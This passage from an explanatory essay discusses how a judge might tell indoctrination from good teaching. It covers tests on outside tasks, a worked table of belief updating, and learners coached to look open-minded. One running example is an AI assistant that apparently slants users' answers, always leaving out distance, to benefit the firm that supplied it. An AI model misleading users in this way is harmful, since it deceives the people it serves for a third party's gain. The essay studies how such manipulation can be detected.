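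People can also disapprove of good teaching. A pupil may resent the years of piano practice that taught them to play, or reject a true conclusion because it is unwelcome. Disapproval after a full explanation gives a judge good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the teacher manipulated anyone.

### Tasks and evidence from outside the lesson

A judge can also set tasks that the teacher didn't choose, which would expose the station claim if enough of the files included distance. But if only one file in ten did, the user's average of 0.1 errors would look like ordinary carelessness. A judge should therefore look at the errors themselves. If the user is almost always right but leaves out distance every time, and the firm that supplied the assistant benefits, the judge can learn more from that pattern than from the average.

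Outside tasks can't help if the person marking them shares the teacher's mistake, as happened with the statistics teacher's answer key. Such tasks are also hard to find for many of the subjects where people worry most about indoctrination. A judge can test a price model on new data, but no dataset contains the correct answer to whether an economic system is just.

The last repair is to check whether the learner still responds to evidence against what the teacher taught. This comes closest to the outcome account of indoctrination and to Kant's objection to a permanent creed. The judge needs some idea of how much the evidence would change a reasonable person's view, but doesn't need to know the right answer on every later task.

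One piece of evidence may not be enough. Suppose three people believe the station claim with different degrees of confidence. They receive independent pieces of evidence, each four times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true.

| Believer | Confidence at the start | After one piece | After five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly sure, weighs evidence | 80% | 50% | 0.4% |
| Very sure, weighs evidence | 99.9% | 99.6% | 49% |
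| Very sure, dismisses evidence | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The two people who are very sure of the claim look almost equally stubborn after one piece of evidence against it, but after five, one of them has come to doubt the claim and the other hasn't moved. The judge should therefore offer several strong, independent pieces of evidence before deciding that someone has a closed mind.

Even then, a learner who doesn't change their view can be reasonable, just as a reader can be right to discount an unreliable newspaper. A learner can also respond too readily. Someone who adopts whatever they heard last would pass the test easily, but would also be easy for the next teacher to manipulate.

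A teacher can prepare learners for this test as well. The students in Callan and Arena's example listen to an objection, discuss it and give a prepared rebuttal, so they appear to be weighing it. The judge could raise an objection the teacher never covered, or ask what evidence would change the student's mind and then look for it. A student who can't name any such evidence, or who changes their answer about what would persuade them once the judge finds it, shows stronger signs of a closed mind than one who argues back.

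A learner may also be open to evidence but never see it. Suppose the judge shows the statistics teacher's user the results of the split-file check, and the user gives up the rule at once. The teacher had passed on a mistake but left the user open to correction. Without seeing those results, the user would have kept building bad models with complete confidence.
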